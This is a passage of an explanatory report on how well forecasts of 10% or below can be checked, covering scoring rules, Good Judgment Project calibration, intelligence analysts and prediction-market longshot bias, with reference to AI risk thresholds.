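# Forecasts of low-probability events and their use in AI risk thresholds

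## What it takes to check a forecast of 10% or less

Low-probability forecasts put the chance of an event below 10%, and very low ones put it below 1%. Drug regulators, intelligence agencies and weather services have worked with such forecasts for decades. People who set limits on AI risks now rely on them too, because the harms that worry them most, such as humans losing control of AI systems, have no past cases to count. These forecasts are used mainly in two kinds of rule. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given size, such as a 1% chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. Whoever sets that level has judged, with or without a number, that the danger below it is small enough to accept.

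Both rules depend on someone's estimate of a small probability being roughly right, and such estimates are unusually hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance of a coup in some country this year. Neither outcome would settle whether the forecast was right, since events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, and a year without a coup was the likely result even if the true chance was 0.3% or 10%. A coup would still be strong evidence for 3% over 0.3%, because it is ten times as likely if 3% is right. But a year without a coup barely favors either forecast, since its probability is 97% under one and 99.7% under the other, and nearly all the outcomes that coup forecasters observe are of this kind.

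Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* about a candidate who loses after a 70% forecast of victory. Nobody can say how much of the miss was poor judgment and how much was bad luck. Only a large collection of forecasts shows a pattern. Forecasts without numbers are even harder to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and if the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that it nearly did or that it still will.

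### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster's number is a credence, a probability that measures how strongly a person believes a claim. On the standard view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), credences must obey the rules of probability. They run from 0 to 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Someone can follow these rules, and so have consistent beliefs, while still giving 1% to things that happen 20% of the time.

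Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 5% of the events given a 5% probability occur. The usual test sorts forecasts into bins by probability and compares each bin with the observed frequency. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, ran an early version on 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, which was consistent with them, but only half of those at 80% or above, so the forecaster needed to lower the high probabilities.

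A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the Church gives each cardinal a 1% chance. One in 100 is elected, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five cardinals given 10% is elected, a rate of 20%, and none of those given 0.5% are. The second forecaster is therefore worse calibrated, even though their forecasts would be more useful to anyone betting on the result.

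The second list has resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that a statistician can always correct poor calibration afterward by replacing each forecast probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. This correction cannot add resolution. It is also hard to make for very low probabilities, because it requires a record of past cases that includes some in which the rare event happened.

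### Scoring a small probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

averaged over questions, and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and published scores can differ by a factor of two for that reason alone.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

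y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Both rules are strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

That guarantee doesn't determine how much a forecaster loses by being wrong, and the two rules differ greatly on this for small probabilities. Here are the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% under each rule.

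| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores of a 1% forecast and a 0.1% forecast differ by only 0.0001. If it does happen, they differ by 0.018. Raising a forecast from 50% to 55% for another event that then happens improves the Brier score by 0.0475, which more than offsets a tenfold error on the rare event. Under the log score, the tenfold error worsens the score by 2.3 points if the rare event happens, while the move from 50% to 55% improves it by only about 0.1. But the log score also barely separates the 1% and 0.1% forecasts if the rare event doesn't happen.

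*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 1 in 400, and another says the event is impossible. The second forecaster gets the better expected Brier score, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Under the log score, the second forecaster would get minus infinity if the event happened even once. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

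Averaging Brier scores across questions makes skill on rare events even harder to see. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the toss-ups averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does moderately well on the toss-ups averages about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. A low average also doesn't show skill by itself. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that even the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities depends on what those probabilities are. That score is 0.25 for a set of toss-ups and 0.0099 for a set of 1% events, so a forecaster can get a very low average by answering only questions on which nothing is likely to happen.

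The conclave example shows that scores can distinguish an informed forecaster from one who says 1% every time when the event is in the data. An average Brier score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. That last term is 0.0099 for the conclave, and it is the whole score of the forecaster who says 1% every time. The informed forecaster pays a calibration penalty of 0.0005 and earns a resolution credit of 0.0019, for a total of 0.0085. The gap is easier to see in the total log score, which is −3.2 for the informed forecaster and −5.6 for the other.

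The log score also has a weakness, which matters most for very low forecasts. It gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens or one forecast at 100% doesn't. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score partly for this reason, because 19% of their forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Some apparent forecasting errors are also mistakes in recording the outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an automated search system decides how questions turned out. If 1% of outcomes are recorded backwards, events with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly gave them 0.1% will look badly overconfident. Paleka and colleagues advise reporting calibration and both scores together, which seems right, though no combination of scores can make up for having too few events.

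### How many events

If a forecaster gives each of 200 independent events a 2% probability and is exactly right, about four should happen, and the count will fall between one and eight 96% of the time. But the count will also fall in that range about 87% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 59% of the time if it is 4%. So 200 events are often too few to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one half or twice as high.

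Larger errors are easier to catch, and a few hundred questions will expose a forecaster who is far off. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves a bound for forecasters whose average calibration error across a whole population of questions is 20 percentage points. Fewer than 10% of samples of 200 questions would show an error below 5 points for such a forecaster, and with 500 questions the bound falls to 0.4%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is less than one point, much smaller than the 20-point error in this result.

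Often the event has not happened at all. If it had the same probability p on each of n independent occasions, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The chance that the event never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

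The rule can also be used to find how many cases without an event are needed to support a claimed rate. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives exact figures for factory inspection systems: 29 cases to support a claim that the rate is at most 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. The same formula gives about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. A forecaster who answered one independent question a day would need 82 years without an event to support a claim of 0.01%.

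People often mistake the upper bound for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients given the agent had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and few doctors would expect the new one to be ten times worse. The analysis uses a prior belief centered on the old rate and gives it only as much weight as data from 28 patients, so the 167 patients without a reaction lower the best estimate to 0.022%. The result still depends on the prior, and if the old rate had been given the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would have stayed close to 0.15%.

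A higher estimate is also not always more cautious. Overstating a medical test's false-positive rate, for example, makes the illness look less likely after a positive result. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was just under 2% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the best estimate of that rate.

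### What counts as another event

All this arithmetic assumes that events are independent, but the events in forecasting questions seldom are. Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, but treated them as 380 questions because many were different people's answers to the same question or one person's updates to an earlier answer. A thousand forecasts of 2% for the same coup show what people think, but they can be checked against only one outcome. Even if all 380 questions had concerned very unlikely events, and none had happened, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be 0.8%.

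Different questions can also depend on a common cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which decided or influenced the answers to many questions about policy in 2025. A forecaster who simply assumed the right winner would have looked skilled on all of them because of one lucky guess. There is a rough statistical correction for this. If 300 questions fall into groups of ten, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves about 55 effective questions. If none of the events happens, the upper bound is then more than 5% instead of 1%. In practice nobody knows the correlation. *ForecastBench* (2024), a running comparison of AI forecasters, assumes independence in its statistical tests. It acknowledges that this may make its results look more certain than they are, though it cites the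 variety of its topics as some reassurance.

Scoring a set of questions before all their deadlines have passed tends to make low forecasts look worse than they are. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" on any day until then, but it can resolve "no" only in 2040. Anyone who scores the resolved questions in 2030 will therefore count the early yeses and none of the noes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew exactly how likely each was at every moment. The perfect forecasts looked too low until the last deadline had passed. Many questions about AI have distant deadlines, so early scores of AI forecasts are prone to this bias.

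Checking a forecast also requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a frequency. To estimate the chance that thieves steal a particular AI company's model this year, one could count thefts from AI companies, software companies or defense contractors, and get three different answers. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including probability as degree of belief. Philosophers used to think it affected only those who define probability as frequency.

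The reference class in a calibration test is every question to which the forecaster gave about the same probability, so the 3% bin may hold questions about coups, earthquakes and product launches. A good record in that bin is evidence about the next 3% forecast only to the extent that the next question resembles the earlier ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* likewise concludes that past calibration indicates future calibration when the questions come from the same population. A calibration score cannot show whether a question about AI catastrophe comes from the same population as a question about next quarter's oil price, so people have to judge that themselves.

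### Coarse, imprecise and miscalibrated

When people complain that a small probability is "rough", they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A coarse probability is one that the forecaster gives only as a word or a broad range. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy before the invasion, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favorable. Current US intelligence guidelines reduce this problem by assigning ranges to words, but "remote" still covers everything from 1% to 5%.

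An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities, because the evidence does not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Its standard example is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and thinking harder will not narrow that range. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a person can see their own state of mind clearly and still judge any single number "unwarranted and arbitrary". Defenders of precise credences think an ideal reasoner would always have a number, and that people fall short only because they lack the computing power and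 self-knowledge.

A precise probability can still be miscalibrated. For example, a forecaster may assign a probability of exactly 0.5% to a kind of event that happens 4% of the time.

Suppose a regulator has set a risk threshold of 3%. If an analyst calls the risk "remote", the regulator can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold, but can ask for a number. If the analyst's credence is a range from 1% to 5%, asking won't help, and the regulator needs either more evidence or a rule for deciding without it. A miscalibrated forecast of 0.5% would pass the threshold, but the regulator can't detect the miscalibration from the number alone, and a track record long enough to reveal it may not exist.

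## The Good Judgment Project and its smallest probabilities

Much of the evidence on how well people forecast world events comes from four tournaments that ran between September 2011 and May 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments and set the questions. Five university teams competed to submit the most accurate probabilities each day. One team, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

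The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They were well educated, but few were specialists in the subjects they forecast. Each year they could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). Volunteers could change a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. The project scored each volunteer's current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores, so someone who was right early scored better than someone who was right only at the end.

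After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental groups, about the top 2% of participants, and put these 60 people, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of their own. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that they beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. Their scores did not slip back toward the average, as would be expected if luck had produced them. They also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question while other volunteers made about 1.5. The project promoted a new top 2% at the end of each later year.

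According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best superforecasters had Brier scores close to that of someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time, which is about 0.13 on the original scale from 0 to 2. Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. But these scores cover questions of every kind, and an overall Brier score is weak evidence of skill on rare events.

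### How often confident forecasts were right

Moore and colleagues studied calibration in the project's first three years, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions and leaving out the superforecasters. For each forecast, they took the outcome that the forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had found an average gap of 9 points. An hour of training in probability reduced overconfidence, and so did working in a team. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people in teams by 0.7.

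The gap was wider among the most confident forecasts. Outcomes given 95% happened 90% of the time. Forecasters declared themselves certain in 7.8% of all forecasts, and they were right in only 84% of those. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the days a question was open were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

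Low probabilities appear in these results only as the complements of high ones. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 95% to one answer gives 5% to the other. So outcomes that forecasters put at 5% happened about 10% of the time, and those they put at 0% happened about 16% of the time.

The analysis also leaves out some small probabilities. If a forecaster gives three candidates 60%, 35% and 5%, only the 60% is included. The analysis then pools people who were sure that something would happen with people who were sure that it wouldn't. Forecasters might be very good at judging a 5% chance of a coup and poor at judging a 5% chance that a popular president will lose an election, and the pooled figure would hide the difference. Limits on AI risk depend on forecasts like the one about the coup, where the unlikely outcome is a dramatic change.

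### Questions chosen to be uncertain

IARPA tried to avoid events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, because it considered them too easy to forecast. A forecast of 5% in these data therefore usually meant either that the forecaster disagreed with IARPA's first impression or that the situation had changed since IARPA wrote the question.

Forecasts often became more extreme only because time had passed. The chance that North Korea will test a nuclear weapon before March 1 might be 20% in the autumn and 2% in the last week of February, because few days remain. Friedman and colleagues used the term "lay-ups", after the easiest shot in basketball, for forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% that people made within two weeks of a question's closing date. They counted 109,240 of these, which was 12% of all the forecasts in their data.

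Low forecasts could still go badly wrong. One question asked whether government forces would be in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as autumn passed without a confrontation. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams' average Brier score on this question was 1.44 out of 2, about the same as for a constant forecast of 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better (1.31). Lowering a forecast as a deadline approaches is correct, though, and one surprise can't show that the teams lowered theirs too far.

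IARPA's choice of questions probably made low forecasts look worse than they would have on an ordinary mix of events. If their judgments are a little noisy, forecasters will sometimes give 5% to an event whose true chance is 20%, and sometimes to one whose true chance is 1%. An ordinary mix includes many events with a 1% chance, which lower the rate at which events forecast at 5% happen. IARPA left out most events that were this unlikely when it wrote the questions.

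The same choice makes the record less relevant to risk thresholds. The volunteers had much less practice with events that almost everyone would put below 10% from the start than with recognizing that something plausible wasn't going to happen. For those unlikely events, the dispute is over whether the chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

### What rounding does to a low forecast

Friedman and colleagues tested whether vaguer forecasts would be less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, made over all four years by 1,832 people, this time including the superforecasters. They divided the probability scale into bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With seven equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 14%, so forecasts of 1%, 5% and 12% all become 7.1%. If the differences between those forecasts were only noise, rounding them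 would not worsen the scores, and might even improve them by correcting overconfidence.

Rounding the superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest bin made their Brier scores 85.8% worse on average and 32.2% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. The highest bin, from 86% to 100%, has the same figures because a 95% forecast that something will happen is also a 5% forecast that it won't. So these results don't isolate forecasts of unlikely events any better than the calibration figures do.

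Under the log score, forecasters as a whole gained from rounding in the lowest bin, by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. This fits the calibration results. Moving a forecast from 0% to 7.1% improves the expected Brier score whenever the event has more than a 3.6% chance, and outcomes that ordinary volunteers had ruled out happened far more often than that. The superforecasters again lost from rounding, by 70.4% on average and 55% at the median, though the average loss was not statistically significant.

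The 85.8% figure is weaker evidence that superforecasters' low probabilities were accurate than it appears, because of how the study calculates it. Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage change in the score for each question, then took the average or median of those percentages. The following example shows what happens when a single forecast of 2% becomes 7.1%.

| | Brier score at 2% | Brier score at 7.1% | Change |
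|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1,176% worse |
| Event happens | 0.960 | 0.862 | 10% better |

Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to 100 events and ten of them happen. The forecaster is badly overconfident, and rounding the forecasts to 7% improves the average Brier score from 0.096 to 0.091. But the average of the percentage changes would show rounding making the scores more than 1,000% worse, because the scores for the 90 events that didn't happen rise by a huge percentage, while the scores for the ten that did barely change. The median would also be misleading, since most of the events didn't happen. Real scores are less extreme because each combines forecasts by many people, but they have the same imbalance. The results support the claim that superforecasters usually had good reason to go below 7%, but they can't establish that events given 2% happened 2% of the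 time.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without detectably worsening their scores. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, cite a similar finding that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% made them less accurate. This is impressive precision for world politics, where many analysts think that even seven levels are too many. But with 11 equal bins, the lowest covers 0 to 9%. Superforecasters may well be able to divide that bin further, since the method was designed to err toward too few bins and measures precision across the whole scale, but it doesn't show how finely they can do so.

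The forecasts were also fairly coarse. Multiples of 10 made up 49% of them, and other multiples of 5 made up another 25%, so in about three-quarters of the data, any forecast below 10% was either 0% or 5%. The finest scale in the analysis has 101 levels, one for each whole percentage. Friedman and colleagues also changed every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite log scores, so their log-score test can't measure differences below 1%. The Brier score barely separates 1% from 0.1%.

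People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar benefits from precision at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, so easy forecasts don't explain the overall result. They also warn that the data are not enough to establish how precisely anyone can forecast events several years away.

### Superforecasters near zero

A direct test would take every forecast in which superforecasters gave an event a probability between 0% and 10%, and count how often the event happened. The published figures come close to this count but do not provide it.

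Mellers and colleagues (2014) plotted a calibration curve from 4,364 forecasts that superforecasters made in the second year. The superforecasters were clearly better calibrated than trained volunteers in ordinary teams, but every point on their curve still showed overconfidence. As in the larger calibration study, the curve plots confidence in the most likely outcome and starts at 50%, so a low probability for an event appears only as high confidence that it won't happen.

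The later data come from Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' services. In *Superforecasters*, a company white paper, Karvetski (2021) compared the company's 219 superforecasters, who made 59,756 forecasts, with 14,179 users of its public website, Good Judgment Open, who made 107,866. The comparison covered 108 questions over six years. The questions were open for an average of 214 days, about twice as long as in the original tournaments.

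The public's lowest group of forecasts averaged 0.4%, but the events in it happened 6.5% of the time, 16 times as often as predicted. Across the whole scale, the public's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for superforecasters. Karvetski concludes that people can take superforecasters' forecasts at "probabilistic face value".

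That conclusion is reasonable for a forecast of 40% but harder to defend for a forecast of 1%. The white paper shows the superforecasters' result near zero only as a point on a graph, and the 1.4 points are an average error over the whole scale. An error of that size hardly matters at 40%, but at 1% it could mean that the events happen 2.4% of the time. The real error near zero may be smaller, since a forecast there can't be much too high, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

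The forecasts also cover only 108 questions. Some questions asked about several ranges, and the analysis counts each range as a separate event. If a question about economic growth offers five ranges, exactly one comes true, and the low probabilities on the other four are closely linked. The calibration curve therefore uses 59,756 forecasts but far fewer independent outcomes. The company has a commercial interest in the result. That is not a reason to reject it, especially since university researchers had already found good calibration in the original tournaments, but an independent count of superforecasters' forecasts below 10% would be stronger evidence.

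### Political experts and intelligence analysts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, had reached much gloomier conclusions in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Moore and colleagues, the political experts in his study were overconfident by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points for short-term outcomes outside their own fields and more than 20 for long-term outcomes within them.

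That last group most resembles AI researchers who forecast the long-term dangers of AI. The comparison is discouraging, because an average error of 20 points is twice as wide as the entire range of low probabilities. That average also covers forecasts of every size, so it doesn't show how often events that experts considered very unlikely happened. Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in using a probability scale and no prompt feedback. The tournament volunteers had some or all of these, depending on their group, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

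Professional intelligence analysts can err in the opposite direction. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their judgments in internal versions of their reports. For example, they called it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts.

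The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called unlikely happened less often than they forecast, and events they called likely happened more often. Mandel and Barnes looked for the formula that would best correct this by pushing forecasts toward 0% and 100%. The formula they chose changes a forecast of 10% to 0.8%, and the closest value to that on the analysts' scale is zero.

The study does not establish that an analyst's "10%" means 0.8%. Mandel and Barnes fitted one curve to forecasts across the whole scale, so the figure for 10% depends partly on what happened to forecasts of 25% and 75%. The analysts also could not express most low probabilities, because their scale had no values between 0 and 10%. The study left out the roughly 20% of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, and two coders who independently judged the same 50 forecasts agreed on 90% of them.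 Judgments this reliable are enough to show that the analysts could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%.

These analysts were too cautious, while Tetlock's experts and the tournament volunteers were too bold. One possible explanation is that the analysts wrote their own forecasts and could include safe ones that IARPA would have rejected as too easy. Mandel and Barnes doubt that this is the main reason, because the analysts were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. They point instead to accountability, since the analysts had to defend each judgment to managers and to skeptical readers in government, and were most cautious on the subjects that mattered most to policy.

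No single correction works for every group. Doubling a 5% forecast would have improved the typical volunteer's calibration and made the Canadian analysts' worse. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy their correction without first studying their own forecasts. Few people who forecast AI catastrophe have a record long enough for such a study, so it is often unclear whether their forecasts should be raised or lowered.

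### Reading forecasts of 5%, 1% and 0.1%

A superforecaster's forecast of 5% can be taken roughly at face value if the question concerns world events and will be settled within months. Given the average error of 1.4 points, the true rate would be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. The same forecast from an ordinary volunteer in the tournaments is better read as about 10%.

At 1%, the source of the forecast matters even more. A risk that a superforecaster puts at 1% would fall below a 3% threshold even if the true rate were 2.4%. A risk put at 0.4% on the public website would exceed the threshold, because events with forecasts averaging 0.4% there happened 6.5% of the time. A superforecaster's 1% can therefore support the claim that a risk is in the low single digits, but not a decision that depends on whether it is 1% or 2%, since nobody has published enough independent cases to tell those apart.

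Both readings are less secure for subjects further from the tournament questions. In the last year of the project, trained volunteers recorded which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Chang and colleagues found that only one principle, using comparison classes (checking how often similar things had happened before), was significantly associated with better scores. This is only a correlation, and the volunteers may have used the principle on easier questions. But it suggests that superforecasters' methods may work less well on events with no close precedent, such as humans losing control of AI systems. Evidence on their AI forecasts is still limited. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to be settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy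 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

None of these records directly supports a forecast of 0.1%. The tournament analysis goes no finer than whole percentages, and the Canadian scale has nothing between 0 and 10%. There are also far too few questions. Testing a 0.1% forecast takes about 3,000 independent cases, but Friedman and colleagues had 380 questions and Karvetski had 108, most of them about events more likely than 0.1%. A superforecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance may be right, but the support for that number has to come from the forecaster's reasoning.

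## Prediction markets, public platforms and AI forecasters

Prediction markets produce thousands of questions, whereas the forecasting tournaments produced a few hundred, few of them about events that looked unlikely from the start. On Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Most people read a price of 5 cents as a 5% forecast, and Kalshi's website displays it that way.

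### What cheap contracts paid

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices from 2021 to April 2025 for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, such as the Oscars or the next day's temperature in a city. They took the last price before each market closed and, where possible, the prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Every trade has one person backing "yes" and another backing "no", so they counted the price each side paid. This gave them 313,972 prices, of which 106,209 were 10 cents or less.

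People who bought these cheap contracts lost more than 60% of their money on average, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. In this pattern, called the favorite-longshot bias, unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply and likely outcomes happen more often. Researchers first documented it in betting on horse races.

The 60% average loss covers all contracts priced from 1 to 10 cents, and the percentage loss varies a lot within that range, so a 5-cent price shouldn't be read as 2%. Bürgi and colleagues show the win rate at each price only in a graph, but they also fitted a straight line relating the profit on "yes" contracts to their price. That line implies that 5-cent contracts won about 3.4% of the time and 10-cent contracts about 8.6%. It also implies a win rate of 0.3% at 2 cents and a negative one at 1 cent, so it is clearly a poor guide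 at the lowest prices. If the 5-cent figure is about right, buyers at that price lost roughly a third of their money before fees, and much of the 60% average loss must come from cheaper contracts.

The 106,209 prices are not all independent, because the same contract can appear on up to 11 days and several contracts can depend on one event. But they cover 12,403 events, more than 30 times the number of questions in the Good Judgment Project data. The bias also appeared in markets of every size, so thin trading doesn't explain it.

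Kalshi allows only whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance can't trade below 1 cent, ten times the price that would match its probability.

### Why a price can exceed a probability

Fees explain a little of the gap. During the study period, Kalshi charged only "takers", the traders who accept an offer someone else posted. The fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or 7% of the price. A taker who bought the other side at 95 cents paid the same fee, so someone who thought the event had a 4.8% chance couldn't expect to profit by betting against a 5% price.

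Disagreement among traders matters more. Suppose their estimates average 2% but range from almost zero to 8%. Only traders near the top of the range will pay 5 cents, and "makers", the traders who post offers and wait, can sell to them. Across all contracts, takers, who accept posted offers, lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%.

If fees and disagreement were the whole explanation, makers should have profited from cheap contracts at the takers' expense. In fact, makers lost money on them too. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce this in a model of the market only by assuming that traders as a group overstate small chances. In the model, the traders' average belief lies a fraction β of the way from the true probability π to 50%:

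average belief = π + β(0.5 − π)

Values of β from 0.06 to 0.12 fit the data best. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and it is modest near the middle of the scale. If β is 0.09, traders believe on average that an event with a 40% chance has a 40.9% chance. But the same β turns 2% into 6.3%, and 0.1% into 4.6%. The model was built to match average returns in ten broad price bands, so the last figure is not a measurement of what traders believe about 0.1% events. Still, a bias too small to notice in an election forecast could greatly distort a very low probability.

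A price can also differ from the traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, a price p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p², so the average belief behind a 5-cent contract could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. Other economists have shown that the price equals the average belief if traders are more cautious with their money and their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

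Traders who know about the bias have little reason to correct it. Someone who is sure that a 5-cent contract has a 3% chance of paying out can buy the other side for 95 cents and gain 2 cents on average, with a 3% chance of losing all 95. The trade is even less attractive for distant events because the money is tied up until the market closes. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of InTrade, an older market, which found that longshots were overpriced well before closing but not near it. Another study found no favorite-longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees. A market on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 would tie up money for many years, and traders who bet on a catastrophe could not collect if it killed everyone.

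### Politics, sports and distance in time

One correction for all markets would be convenient, but Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that the bias varies with the subject and with how far away the event is. Le analyzed 292 million trades on 327,000 contracts, from Kalshi and from Polymarket, a largely unregulated exchange that runs on a blockchain. For each subject and time to closing, Le estimated a slope b that best converts prices into observed frequencies:

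corrected probability = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

If b is 1, prices need no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which is the favorite-longshot bias. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

On Kalshi, political and sports markets differ in how accurate their prices are, at least in the last month before closing. Sports prices were close to accurate up to a week ahead, with slopes between 0.90 and 1.10, while political slopes were mostly between 1.3 and 1.8. In a political market a week from closing, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

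| Subject and time to closing | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, 2 days to a week | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Politics, more than a month | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Sports, 2 days to a week | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Sports, more than a month | 0.6% | 2.0% |

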